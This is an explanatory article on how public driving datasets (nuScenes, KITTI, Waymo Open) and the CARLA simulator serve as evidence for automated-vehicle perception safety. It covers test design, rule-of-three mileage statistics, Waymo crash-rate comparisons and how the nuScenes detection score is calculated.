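# Public driving datasets and simulators as evidence for perception safety: nuScenes, CARLA and their limits

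## How driving datasets and simulators test perception

Perception is the part of an automated vehicle that uses sensor signals to work out which objects are nearby, what they are, where they are and how they are moving. Public evidence about how well it works comes mostly from recorded datasets and simulators. A recorded dataset contains sensor data from real drives in which people have marked the objects and their positions. A simulator is a program that generates an artificial street and the signals a car's sensors would pick up there. Two of the best known are nuScenes, a dataset from Boston and Singapore released in full in 2019, and CARLA, an open-source simulator that dates from 2017. Both supply ground truth, the annotated or simulator-generated object positions and classes against which testers score a system's detections.

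### What perception does and how it fails

*A Survey on Simulators for Testing Self-Driving Cars* (Kaur, Taghavi and colleagues, 2021) divides perception into hardware, the sensors that collect data, and software, the programs that interpret the data for later decisions. In the usual design, the software produces a list of boxes, one per object, each with a class, position, size and heading. A planning program then picks a path and speed, and a controller converts these into steering, throttle and brake. The planner gets no other information about the traffic, so an error in the list carries over into the path and speed it picks.

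A perception failure is a missed, invented, misclassified, misplaced or late detection of something that matters to driving. The last condition is important, because overlooking a car parked behind a wall harms nobody. One example of each kind:

- Missed: the system reports nothing where a cyclist in dark clothes is crossing.
- Invented: the system reports a vehicle where there is only a radar echo from a wet road.
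- Misclassified: the system reports a wheelchair user as a cyclist, and the planner allows for the wrong speed.
- Misplaced: the system puts a stopped lorry 40 metres ahead when it is 30 metres ahead.
- Late: the system first reports a pedestrian a full second after she has stepped out from behind a van.

An average can hide late detections. A detector that finds a pedestrian in nine frames out of ten looks good whichever frame it misses, but if it misses the first, the car may no longer have room to stop. The nuScenes tracking metrics, which score how well a system follows an object from frame to frame, therefore include the time the system takes to pick up the object and the length of the longest gap in tracking it. *nuScenes Revisited* (Fong, Liong and colleagues, 2025) explains that losing an object for several seconds is worse than losing it often but briefly.

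Most automated cars carry several types of sensor because each has its own weaknesses, which Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues (2019) describe in *nuScenes*. A camera records edges, colour and lighting, which helps to tell a bus from a billboard, but judging distance from a flat image is hard. Lidar times the return of laser pulses to measure positions very accurately in three dimensions, but it produces only a sparse cloud of points and typically reaches no further than 50 to 150 metres. Radar reaches 200 to 300 metres and measures how fast an object is approaching or receding from the change in frequency of the echo (the Doppler effect), but its returns are sparser and less precisely located than lidar's. It also picks up false echoes from wet roads and windows, which often confused non-expert annotators, according to Fong and colleagues. A camera-only system is therefore more likely to misplace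 objects, and a claim about perception is hard to assess without knowing which sensors were used.

How the driving system is built also matters. *CARLA* (Dosovitskiy, Ros and colleagues, 2017), the paper that introduced the simulator, compared two designs. The modular system had separate parts for perception, planning and control. A neural network classified each pixel of the camera image as road, sidewalk, lane marking, moving object or other static matter, and a planner with hand-written rules used the result to follow the road, turn or stop for a hazard. The end-to-end systems used a single network to turn the camera image into steering, throttle and brake commands. One learned by imitating about 14 hours of human driving, another by trial and error with a reward.

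With a modular system, testers can extract the list of boxes and score it. An end-to-end system may not produce such a list, in which case a perception failure shows only in how the car drives. KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026), a post from November, presents a camera-only end-to-end model that trains in less than a day on one machine with eight graphics processors. Its developers test it on six driving benchmarks. According to the post, earlier fully open models either ran on a single benchmark or needed separately tuned weights for each one. Readers who see several good scores for such a model should check that the same weights produced them all.

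### The making of nuScenes

nuScenes takes its name from nuTonomy, a company that MIT researchers founded and that later became Motional. In 2016 nuTonomy opened a pilot taxi service with self-driving cars in the One North district of Singapore, and it later used the same vehicles to collect the dataset. People drove them for the purpose, however. Fong and colleagues, who include makers of the dataset, state that expert drivers were at the wheel, so the recordings show how a careful human moves through traffic and hold no record of a driving system's decisions.

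The nuScenes team collected data in both cities with two Renault Zoe electric cars that had identical sensor layouts. Each car carried six cameras and five radars, which together covered the full circle around it, and a spinning roof lidar with 32 beams and a range of up to 70 metres. The cameras took 12 pictures a second and the lidar made 20 turns a second. The engineers triggered each camera as the lidar beam swept across the middle of its view, because otherwise a moving car would appear in one place in the image and in another in the lidar points. The team discarded any scene where it found no acceptable match between the two. The radars had no such trigger, and their data can be noticeably out of step with the rest.

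The nuScenes team first chose 15 hours of driving from a larger body of recordings, covering 242 kilometres at an average of 16 km/h. It then picked 1,000 scenes of 20 seconds by hand, about five and a half hours in total, favouring busy, rare or difficult situations. Scale AI annotated two moments per second, known as keyframes, for a total of 40,000. At each keyframe, annotators drew a three-dimensional box around every object in 23 classes that at least one lidar or radar point touched. They drew 1.4 million boxes, or about 35 per keyframe, of which 20 on average are vehicles and 7 are pedestrians.

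The half-second gap between keyframes is short at the speeds in these recordings. In that time a car covers a little over two metres at 16 km/h and seven metres at 50 km/h. The release also includes the sensor data between keyframes, but without hand-made boxes.

KITTI, which a German project recorded in Karlsruhe and released in 2012, was the standard dataset before nuScenes. Fong and colleagues credit it with opening multi-sensor driving data to a broad community, but consider it too small and too uniform for work on commercial robotaxis. KITTI has boxes only for objects in front of the car, so a detector could score well and still fail to detect a motorcycle approaching from behind. The figures below, all from Caesar and colleagues, compare KITTI with nuScenes and with the Waymo Open Dataset, which followed later in 2019.

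| | KITTI | nuScenes | Waymo Open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year | 2012 | 2019 | 2019 |
| Scenes | 22 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Hours | 1.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Annotated frames | 15,000 | 40,000 | 200,000 |
| 3D boxes | 200,000 | 1.4 million | 12 million |
| Object classes | 8 | 23 | 4 |
| Night and rain | neither | both | both |
| Radar | no | yes | no |
| Places | Karlsruhe | Boston, Singapore | three in the US |

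Waymo's count of 12 million boxes in the table is higher than that of nuScenes mostly because Waymo's annotators labelled ten frames a second, while those of nuScenes labelled two. The two datasets contain the same amount of driving, so a box count measures labelling effort more than variety of situations.

Later datasets specialised. Argoverse 2, from 2021, has cameras and lidar but no radar. It adds 3D lane shapes, ground height at 30-centimetre intervals, and a companion dataset for detecting when the street no longer matches the map. Others added better radar or bad weather, or were recorded from trucks. The Bosch Street Dataset of 2024 is more than a hundred times larger than earlier datasets with comparable radar, but it is private, as the largest datasets are. NVIDIA trained its driving model Alpamayo 1 on 80,000 hours of proprietary driving data, according to KE:SAI, which is more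 than 14,000 times the length of nuScenes. The nuScenes dataset is now tiny as training data, but it remains useful as a common test that anyone can repeat, and researchers can use it for free in non-commercial work.

### What CARLA is

CARLA, short for "Car Learning to Act", is a driving simulator that runs on Unreal Engine, software for making video games. It grew out of earlier work by the researcher Germán Ros and Antonio López, a professor at the Computer Vision Center in Barcelona, according to Unreal Engine's *CARLA democratizes autonomous vehicle R&D with free open-source simulator* (2019). Dosovitskiy and colleagues said they built it because few research groups can afford even one robotic car, and because some scenes, such as a child running into the road, are too dangerous to stage.

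CARLA is split into a server and a client. The server simulates the town, its physics and its traffic, and renders what each sensor would record. The client runs the driving system being tested. At every step, the client receives sensor readings and sends back steering, throttle and brake commands, which the server uses to move the car. The tester can use a separate set of commands to restart the scene, change the weather, add pedestrians or mount another camera.

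The CARLA server places every object, so it can return the exact location and bounding box of each vehicle and pedestrian without human annotation. Its pseudo-sensors give the true distance or class of every pixel. A tester can run the same planner once on the perception system's output and once on the true values, then measure how much the perception errors change the driving.

Testers usually treat this ground truth as perfect, and they nearly always can, but the code that produces it can contain errors. CARLA's *LATEST Changes* records that in 2026 the developers corrected the boxes around pedestrians, which had been centred on an internal reference point and did not line up with the visible figure. Anyone who scored a detector against the old boxes could have counted a correct detection as misplaced. The same list includes a correction to the documentation, which had described 22 object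 classes for one sensor when the software used 29.

The first version of CARLA was small, with two towns (2.9 and 1.4 kilometres of road), 16 vehicle models, 50 pedestrian models and 18 combinations of weather and light. The camera was the only real sensor it simulated. CARLA added lidar in March 2018, in the release announced in its first blog post (CARLA, 2018), and radar in December 2019, according to its release history. CARLA results from 2017 and 2020 can therefore be based on different sensors.

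The version of CARLA matters even more now that the project has split in two. In December 2024 the developers moved CARLA to a newer generation of the game engine, Unreal Engine 5, with much better lighting and detail. At first the new version lacked much of the old content. The weather was fixed at daylight, with no rain or fog, and Town 10 was the only familiar town that remained (MattRoweEAIF, 2024, *CARLA 0.10.0 Release with Unreal Engine 5.5!*). Development on Unreal Engine 4 continued in parallel, and release 0.9.16, from September 2025, added left-hand traffic and a wheelchair model. The wheelchair model was added partly to stop detectors trained on CARLA images from mistaking wheelchair users for cyclists (MattRoweEAIF, 2025, *CARLA 0.9.16 Release*).

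By December 2026 the current release was CARLA 1.0, which runs on Unreal Engine 5.8. CARLA's documentation describes cities, highways and rural roads, adjustable weather, and cameras, lidars and radars that provide data with ground truth. In the middle of the year, CARLA's *Downloads* page still listed 0.9.16 as the latest release on the older line. Anyone citing a CARLA test should name the version, and readers have reason to question how a rain test on version 0.10.0 was run.

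### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

In an open-loop test, a system processes a fixed recording, so its output does not affect what it receives next. In a closed-loop test, the system's actions, such as braking, change the vehicle's motion and therefore what it observes next.

Suppose a car is travelling at 50 km/h (about 14 m/s) when a pedestrian steps out 25 metres ahead. The human driver in the recording immediately brakes at 7 m/s² and stops after 14 metres, 11 metres short of the pedestrian. A tester then runs a detector on this recording, and it finds the pedestrian one second late. At two keyframes a second, the detector misses her in two keyframes and finds her in all the later ones, so its score drops slightly. Those later images come from a car that is already slowing down because the human braked.

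In a closed-loop test of the same event, the detector makes the same error, but nobody brakes for the system. The car travels 14 metres during the lost second. It starts braking 11 metres from the pedestrian but needs 14 metres to stop, so it hits the pedestrian at about 22 km/h.

The open-loop test is still useful because it isolates perception from the rest of the system, so good planning cannot make up for a weak detector. A closed-loop result reflects both perception and planning. A car driving at 15 km/h would have stopped in time despite the late detection, so its collision-free record would tell a reader little about its perception.

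Testers usually use recorded data for open-loop tests and simulators for closed-loop ones, but not always. They can save images from CARLA and score a detector on them as on any recording. Recorded data can also be used in closed-loop tests. For example, CARLA 0.9.16 integrated NuRec, an NVIDIA tool that learns a three-dimensional scene from real sensor data and renders it from a new viewpoint or along a new path. A car in such a scene can leave the route the human driver took, but the images away from that route are the software's reconstruction of what the sensors would have recorded.

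### Real signals or a free choice of events

A dataset like nuScenes is useful because its sensor data is real. Its cameras recorded actual sunlight, wet asphalt and worn paint, and its lidar points came from actual cars and people. Every team uses the same recordings, so when two detectors perform differently under the same rules, the cause lies in the detectors. But the recordings can't be changed. If no child ran into the road during the five and a half hours nuScenes covers, testers can't use it to find out how a system would have responded.

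In a simulator, the tester chooses the events. A child can run into the road at any distance, at noon or sunset, in sun or rain, and the tester can repeat the run with one thing changed. Kaur and colleagues give this control as one of the main reasons to use simulation, since tests on public roads are unsafe, costly and hard to reproduce. They add that such a test is only as good as the simulator and its scenarios. A detector may miss a rendered pedestrian because she looks unrealistic, or find her easily because the rendered street is less cluttered than a real one.

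For this reason, simulated mileage alone is poor evidence about perception. Kaur and colleagues report that Waymo had driven 20 million miles on public roads by 2019 and 15 billion in simulation. They also report that Waymo and Uber did not use highly detailed simulators, and so did not test their perception models in simulation. If so, the simulated miles tested how the software drove when given a description of what was on the road.

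## Stating the safety claim and the driving it would need

A test result can support a safety claim only if the claim is specific enough to be proved wrong. The claim has to state the software version, the kind of failure, a maximum failure rate, a level of confidence and the operational design domain, meaning the roads, speeds, weather and times of day the system is built for. For example, a developer could claim with 95% confidence that, on dry streets in central Boston by day, version 7 misses a pedestrian in the car's path for more than half a second at a rate below once per 100,000 km. A reader can work out how much driving it would take to support that claim.

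### Four uses of test evidence

Testers gather evidence for four purposes, and each needs a different kind.

| Purpose | Example claim | What supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Finding failures | "The detector misses wheelchair users behind parked vans at dusk." | One confirmed case, however unusual the situation |
| Comparing two versions | "Version 8 misses fewer cyclists than version 7." | Both versions on the same inputs, and enough of them to rule out luck |
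| Passing or failing a system | "The car stopped for the child dummy in all 20 runs at 40 km/h." | Scenarios, number of runs and pass mark, all fixed before the test |
| Estimating risk in operation | "In Phoenix the car hits a pedestrian less than once in 10 million km." | A very large amount of driving with the same mix of situations as the real service |

An engineer looking for failures tests the system in the hardest situations. Ten failures in a hundred such runs give her problems to fix, but they don't show how often the system fails on the road, where those situations may be rare. Ordinary driving shows that rate, but it is a slow way to find failures because most of it is uneventful.

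Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, covered three of the four purposes in one assessment. They tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source system designed to drive without human supervision under set conditions, in simulation and on a University of Michigan test track. It had 6 of the 14 driving competencies they tested for. Its crash rate was about 3 per thousand miles, roughly 1,000 times the average human driver's. They also found previously unknown unsafe scenarios. Developers can use the competency results and the new scenarios to decide what to fix, and the crash rate to judge how far the system is from public use.

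If a system crashed once every 330 miles, a few thousand miles of driving would be enough to show that it is worse than people. It takes far more driving to show that a system is safe.

### The rule of three

Suppose a car has the same small chance p of failing in every kilometre, and that each kilometre is independent of the others. The chance that it drives n kilometres without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest p that is still plausible after a clean run, set this chance to 5%:

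(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

To claim with 95% confidence that a system fails no more than once in a given distance, a tester has to drive three times that distance without a failure. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For example, 3,000 km without a failure supports a claim of no more than one failure per 1,000 km. The true rate may be much lower, but the tester can't conclude that from this drive alone.

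The factor depends on the confidence level. It rises to 4.6 for 99% confidence and falls to 0.7 for 50%, a level the car industry sometimes uses for components. It also grows with each failure. For 95% confidence, it is about 4.7 after one failure and 6.3 after two. Developers can't avoid this by fixing the fault and leaving the failure out of the count, because the earlier kilometres were driven by a different system.

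The rule applies to runs as well as kilometres. A car that stops for a dummy in 20 runs out of 20 could still fail in about one run in seven.

### nuScenes as mileage

At the recordings' average speed of 16 km/h, the 5.5 hours of annotated scenes in nuScenes cover about 88 km. If a detector made no mistakes over that distance, the rule of three would put the upper bound on its failure rate at one per 29 km. Researchers usually report scores on the 150 validation scenes, which they keep out of training. These cover about 13 km, so a flawless run would give an upper bound of one failure per 4 km, or about one every 15 minutes at the same average speed.

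The rule of three doesn't hold for nuScenes keyframes, because it assumes independent trials and the keyframes come in runs of 40 from the same 20-second scene. If a detector finds a parked bus in one keyframe, it will very probably find it half a second later, when the bus, the light and the street are almost the same. Caesar and colleagues found that labels made twice a second can be interpolated reliably to 10 or 20 a second, so neighbouring frames contain little new information. Zero failures in 40,000 keyframes therefore doesn't support the limit of one failure in about 13,000 that the rule would give.

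Survey statisticians have a standard correction for this kind of grouping:

effective trials = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here n is the number of keyframes, m is the number per scene (40) and ρ is the correlation between the results for two keyframes of the same scene. The 40,000 keyframes are equivalent to about 8,200 independent trials if ρ is 0.1 and about 1,950 if it is 0.5. If a detector always succeeds or fails on a whole scene, they are equivalent to 1,000. The scenes are not fully independent either, because the nuScenes team cut all 1,000 from 84 recordings, about 12 from each, and scenes from the same recording have the same weather and often the same streets.

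The other problem is that people picked the scenes by hand for being busy, rare or difficult, and adding more scenes of the same kind would not solve it. Most of the data comes from intersections, for example. Suppose a detector fails once per 10 km at intersections and once per 1,000 km elsewhere. If intersections make up 60% of the test distance but only 10% of ordinary driving, the detector fails about once per 17 km in the test and once per 92 km on the road.

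In this example the test makes the detector look worse than it is, but a test can also make a detector look better. Slow city recordings contain few situations where a car must detect a stopped lorry from far away at 100 km/h. Testers can correct for uneven sampling when they know how likely each scene was to be chosen, but they can't work that out for scenes that people picked because they looked interesting.

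The hand-picking matters much less when testers compare two detectors, since both face the same difficult scenes. It even helps them find failures.

### The miles needed to match human drivers

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report from the US research institute RAND, calculates how far automated cars would have to drive to show that they are as safe as human drivers. Its benchmark is the 2013 US rate of 1.09 deaths, 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles. All the results below use 95% confidence.

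| What the test has to show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than people's, after a run with no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The car's rate to within 20%, if it equals people's | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate 20% lower than people's, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

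The figure in the first row comes from the rule of three. Dividing 3 by 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles gives about 275 million miles, which is five million times the distance covered in the nuScenes scenes. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to drive that far.

The second row depends on how many deaths occur. The relative error of a count is about 1.96 divided by the square root of the count, so an error of 20% requires about 96 deaths. At the human death rate, that many deaths would take 8.8 billion miles of driving.

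For the third row, let h be the human rate and r the car's true rate. The distance needed is:

n = r × (1.645 + 0.842)² / (h − r)²

The two numbers in brackets set the confidence level and the 80% chance of detecting a real improvement. The difference between the rates is squared, so a small improvement takes far more miles to prove than a large one. Kalra and Paddock calculated that a car 5% better than human drivers would need 215 billion miles to prove it.

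These are minimum distances because Kalra and Paddock treated the human rate as exactly known, although police records miss many crashes and the death rate had fallen from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994. They concluded that road testing could not settle the question before cars went on sale, and recommended adding simulation, scenario tests and pilot projects. Some later estimators combine simulated and real samples to try to reduce the distance.

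Under the formula, the required distance drops steeply if a car is far safer than human drivers, because the difference between the rates is then large. This is especially true for injuries and crashes, which are much more common than deaths.

### Waymo's crash record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver. Its comparison with human drivers gives these results per million miles:

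| Crashes involving | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| An airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| A serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

Waymo takes its own crashes from the reports that US regulators require of all companies operating automated vehicles, and it counts them whoever was at fault. The human benchmark comes from police crash records and mileage data for the same counties, excluding freeways. Waymo raises the human injury rate because about 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police, and it gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), published in a peer-reviewed journal, describes the method and covers 56.7 million miles. Waymo's director of safety research is one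 of its co-authors.

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), an independent study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), covers about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024. Companies had to report even trivial contacts, so the researchers read descriptions of 736 crashes, from Waymo and other operators, and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They answered yes or maybe for 159, of which 64 involved driverless Waymo cars. Waymo's rate of such crashes was 68% lower than that of human drivers in the same areas, and its rate of injury crashes was 81% lower. In Austin, where there was little data, its overall rate was 3% higher.

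Both analyses find that Waymo has a lower injury crash rate than human drivers, but the size of the reduction depends heavily on the human benchmark. For San Francisco, Waymo's benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues' is 1.27. They averaged over the whole urban area and did not add unreported crashes. The adjustment for unreported crashes accounts for a factor of about 1.5, so much of the rest probably comes from the weight Waymo gives to the busy districts where it operates. That weighting is reasonable, but the result is very sensitive to it. Waymo's own San Francisco rate of 0.67 is 90% below the higher benchmark and 47% below the lower one, though the second comparison is harsh because it ignores the extra risk of those districts.

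*We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Zipper, 2026) reports several other objections. Henry Liu, who led the Autoware assessment, points out that Waymo has mostly driven on streets with limits of 35 mph or less, while people also drive on faster roads. Excluding freeways from the benchmark only partly answers this objection. The engineer Missy Cummings asks how much remote staff contribute to the safety record. Waymo replies that an outside auditor found its remote assistance in line with industry practice.

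Another objection is that driverless cars often carry no passengers, so fewer people can get hurt. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, estimated this effect across all US operators of driverless cars. In the sample, 28% of driverless crashes involved an injury, compared with 66% of human crashes. Among driverless crashes with someone on board, the share was 44%, so empty cars accounted for about 42% of the gap. These figures measure how severe crashes are, not how often they happen. Waymo answers that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board, and crashes with airbag deployments fell by the same 82%, so empty cars are unlikely to explain most of its advantage.

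The result also depends on which human drivers are used for comparison. Waymo, like Teoh and colleagues, compares with everyone on the road, including drunk and distracted drivers. A report from Hunter College and the campaign group Open Plans instead used New York's professional ride-hail drivers, and put Waymo's rate of crashes causing death or serious injury at 1.5 times theirs. The newsletter Changing Lanes disputes this and notes that a single incident makes up a third of the statistical case. So few events can't support a firm conclusion either way.

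Waymo's cars haven't driven far enough to show whether their death rate is higher or lower than that of US drivers. By January 2026 they had been involved in two fatal crashes in about 127 million miles, although the company was not directly responsible for either. Matthew Raifman, a researcher quoted by Zipper, calculates that this is a higher death rate than the US average of about one per 80 million miles, or 1.25 per 100 million. But two events over that distance are consistent with a true rate from about 0.2 to 5.7 per 100 million miles, which includes the US average. The engineer Philip Koopman estimated that a clear comparison would need about 2 billion miles. Waymo agrees that it can't yet draw conclusions about deaths alone.

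In *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress*, Koopman had earlier used the rule of three to estimate that, at 50,000 rides a week, Waymo would need about 20 years without a death to show that it matched average drivers. The fleet has since grown so quickly that it has nearly reached the 300 million miles in his estimate, but the two fatal crashes mean that it no longer meets the condition of no deaths.

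The evidence is strong that Waymo's cars have a lower rate of injury crashes than the average driver on the city streets where they operate. This evidence doesn't extend to other companies, because operators must report crashes but not miles (IIHS, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, 2026), and only Waymo publishes enough mileage for researchers to calculate a rate.

### What the mileage does not reveal

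A crash rate measures the whole system, so it doesn't show which component failed. Most perception failures cause no crash, so they don't appear in crash records. A detector could have a serious weakness for millions of miles before it led to a crash.

Crashes are also hard to trace to a cause. In 53 of the 64 Waymo crashes that Teoh and colleagues studied, the Waymo car was not the striking vehicle. If a car brakes hard for an object that isn't there and the driver behind runs into it, the report will list the braking car as the vehicle that was hit. Jang considered whether harsh braking could distort the comparison and found no sign of it in rear-end crashes, but the crash reports aren't enough to rule out harsh braking as a factor in a particular crash. Operators write the descriptions and often redact parts of them. To find out whether the detector, the planner or the other driver caused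 the crash, an investigator needs the car's logs.

A crash rate also describes past software. Waymo combines the miles of all its versions because splitting them would leave too few crashes for a reliable comparison. Koopman argues that companies should "reset the odometer" after a major update, since new software can introduce new faults. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, also note that software changes can require new evidence. Waymo approves new versions through a separate process of tests and acceptance criteria, and later uses the crash record to check whether that process worked.

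Waymo's human benchmark for serious-injury crashes is 0.21 per million miles. By the rule of three, a new version starting again from zero would have to drive about 14 million miles without such a crash to show that its rate is below the human level. Waymo's cars drive millions of miles a week, so this would take weeks, and the public would be exposed to any new fault in the meantime. Showing the same for deaths would take about 275 million miles without a fatal crash, slightly more than Waymo's cars had driven in total up to June 2026.

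## Reading a nuScenes detection score

Most research papers on perception report the nuScenes detection score (NDS), and few report crash rates. The NDS measures how closely a detector's boxes match the annotated ones, on a scale from 0 to 100. Half of the score is mean average precision (mAP), which depends on how many objects the detector finds and how many of its detections are false. The other half comes from five measures of how accurate the matched boxes are.

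### From boxes to average precision

A detector gives each box a class and a confidence between 0 and 1. The scoring program takes one class at a time and works through the boxes from the most to the least confident. A box is correct if its centre is within a set distance, measured along the ground, of the centre of an annotated object of the same class, and no earlier box has been matched to that object. Any other box is a false detection.

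Suppose the recordings contain 100 pedestrians. If the tester keeps only boxes with a confidence above 0.8, 50 boxes may remain, of which 45 are correct. Precision, the share of boxes that are correct, is then 90%, and recall, the share of pedestrians found, is 45%. If the tester lowers the threshold to 0.3, 160 boxes may remain, of which 80 are correct, so precision falls to 50% and recall rises to 80%. Plotting precision against recall at every threshold gives a curve, and average precision (AP) is the area under it. The nuScenes rules discard the parts of the curve where either value is below 10%, because results there are noisy, and rescale the rest so that a perfect detector gets 100.

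The program repeats this for four matching distances (0.5, 1, 2 and 4 metres) and averages the results. A detector that found every pedestrian with no false detections, but placed each one 1.5 metres from their true position, would score 0 at the two shorter distances and 100 at the two longer ones, giving an AP of 50. The mAP is the average AP over ten classes, which leave out wheelchairs and pushchairs, among other things.

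AP combines misses, false detections and position errors over all confidence thresholds, while a car on the road uses one threshold. An AP of 90 for pedestrians therefore doesn't mean that the detector finds 90% of them.

### The five accuracy errors

The scoring program measures accuracy only on boxes that match an object within 2 metres.

| Error | What it measures | Classes left out |
|---|---|---|
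| Translation | Distance between the two centres, in metres | None |
| Scale | 1 minus the overlap of the boxes after lining up their centres and headings | None |
| Orientation | Difference in heading, in radians | Traffic cones |
| Velocity | Difference in velocity, in m/s | Cones and barriers |
| Attribute | Share of wrong labels such as "sitting" or "standing" | Cones and barriers |

The program averages each error over the classes, then combines them with mAP, written here as a fraction:

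NDS = (5 × mAP + sum of (1 − min(1, error))) / 10

An error of 0 adds 10 points to the final score out of 100, and an error of 1 or more adds nothing. The units determine how much each error counts relative to the others, so half a metre of position error lowers the score as much as half a metre per second of velocity error or about 29 degrees of heading error.

### A tie on mAP in 2019

Two detectors that Caesar and colleagues compared in 2019 show how the formula works. PointPillars, a fast detector that uses only lidar, got an mAP of 30.5 on the test set. MonoDIS, the best camera-only entry in that year's nuScenes challenge, got 30.4. Their NDS values were far apart:

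| Component | PointPillars | Points | MonoDIS | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mAP | 30.5 | 15.25 | 30.4 | 15.2 |
| Translation error | 0.52 m | 4.8 | 0.74 m | 2.6 |
| Scale error | 0.29 | 7.1 | 0.26 | 7.4 |
| Orientation error | 0.50 rad | 5.0 | 0.55 rad | 4.5 |
| Velocity error | 0.32 m/s | 6.8 | 1.55 m/s | 0 |
| Attribute error | 0.37 | 6.3 | 0.13 | 8.7 |
| **NDS** | | **45.3** | | **38.4** |

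Velocity accounts for almost all of the difference. MonoDIS scores zero for velocity because its average error is above 1 m/s, and it would also score zero with an error of 10 m/s. A single camera image contains little direct information about movement. Lidar detectors have the same problem when they use only one turn of the sensor. In a separate test, PointPillars' velocity error was 1.21 m/s with one turn and 0.34 m/s with five.

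Some of the points don't reflect perception. Instead of training PointPillars to estimate attributes, Caesar and colleagues gave every box the most common attribute for its class, which earned 6.3 points.

### The classes behind the average

Although the two detectors tie on mAP, they are good at finding different things:

| Class | PointPillars AP | MonoDIS AP |
|---|---|---|
| Car | 68.4 | 47.8 |
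| Pedestrian | 59.7 | 37.0 |
| Traffic cone | 30.8 | 48.7 |
| Bicycle | 1.1 | 24.5 |
| Construction vehicle | 4.1 | 7.4 |

PointPillars has the higher NDS of the two but finds almost no bicycles, which are thin and return few lidar points. The average gives all ten classes equal weight, so a good result on traffic cones can make up for a bad one on cyclists. Megvii, the lidar detector that won the 2019 challenge, did far better, with an mAP of 52.8 and an NDS of 63.3.

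PointPillars' 1% AP for bicycles understates how well it detects cyclists on the road. The AP rose to 30% when Caesar and colleagues counted only boxes on roads and sidewalks. They think bicycles elsewhere are mostly parked and partly hidden.

The accuracy half of NDS can favour a detector that misses most objects. PointPillars has a translation error of 0.31 metres for bicycles, compared with 0.71 metres for MonoDIS, because the program measures it only on the bicycles each detector found. However, if a detector never reaches 10% recall on a class, the rules set all its errors for that class to 1. If PointPillars had fallen below that level on bicycles, its NDS would have dropped by about 3 points and its mAP by only 0.1.

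### Centre distance or box overlap

KITTI, the older benchmark, matches boxes by overlap, which is the volume two boxes share divided by the volume they cover together. The overlap must be at least 70% for a car and at least 50% for a pedestrian or a bicycle. The same position error reduces the overlap more for a small object than for a large one. If a detector places a 4.5-metre-long car 0.4 metres too far forward, the overlap is still 84%. The same error on a pedestrian whose box is 0.6 metres wide leaves an overlap of 20%, which counts as both a miss and a false detection.

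Caesar and colleagues scored the same detectors by overlap and by centre distance. With overlap, camera detectors got an AP of zero on pedestrians and bicycles, so they could not be ranked. With a centre-distance threshold of 2 metres, MonoDIS was clearly the best camera detector, and on bicycles it beat both lidar detectors, PointPillars and Megvii. They concluded that centre distance is the fairer way to compare cameras with lidar.

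A more tolerant rule can change the ranking further. Fong and colleagues describe a later metric, LET-3D-AP, that allows larger errors in the distance to an object, and under it some camera detectors outperform lidar detectors. Distance is the information a planner needs most when it decides whether to brake, though the metric may be a reasonable way to credit a camera for seeing an object. A 4-metre match is also generous for safety, since a traffic lane is about 3.5 metres wide. A detector can place a pedestrian who is in the road on the sidewalk and still get credit.

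### Scores in 2025 and 2026

*Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving* (October 2026) measured several published camera-lidar detectors under one protocol, without combining models or averaging predictions over altered copies of the input. It also gives the mAP of StreamPETR, a camera detector. The table also includes LION, which tops a third-party list of lidar-only results. StreamPETR's figure is for the test scenes, and the other three rows are for the validation scenes.

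| Sensors | Detector | mAP | NDS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cameras | StreamPETR | 55.0 | not given |
| Lidar | LION | 68.0 | 72.1 |
| Cameras and lidar | BEVFusion | 68.5 | not given |
| Cameras and lidar | GAFusion | 72.1 | not given |

The first, third and fourth rows come from *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving* (2026) and the LION row from *3D Object Detection On Nuscenes Lidar Only*. StreamPETR, which uses only cameras, has a higher mAP than the lidar detector that won in 2019.

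*3D Object Detection On Nuscenes*, another third-party list, reports higher scores. Its top entry, a camera-lidar detector called EA-LSS, has an mAP of 77 and an NDS of 78, with a velocity error of 0.20 m/s and a translation error of 0.23 metres. BEVFusion-e, a version of BEVFusion that combines several models, has an mAP of 75. This is 6.5 points above the single model in the table, but a car may not have the computing power to run such a combination in real time.

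Readers should also check whether a detector used future images. According to Fong and colleagues, BEVFormer v2, a camera detector, improved its NDS from 49.8 to 52.9 by using images recorded after the moment being scored. Future images are useful for labelling recordings automatically, but a moving car doesn't have them.

The choice between validation and test scenes matters less. Fong and colleagues compared 32 detectors across three datasets and found that the median mAP gap between validation and test scenes was 1.6% on nuScenes, 3.8% on Waymo's dataset and 3.6% on KITTI. They also observe that progress on the nuScenes leaderboard has slowed. Detectors that combine cameras with radar are still catching up with lidar, and their NDS gap to a lidar-only detector fell from 22.4 points in 2020 to 8.1 in 2023.

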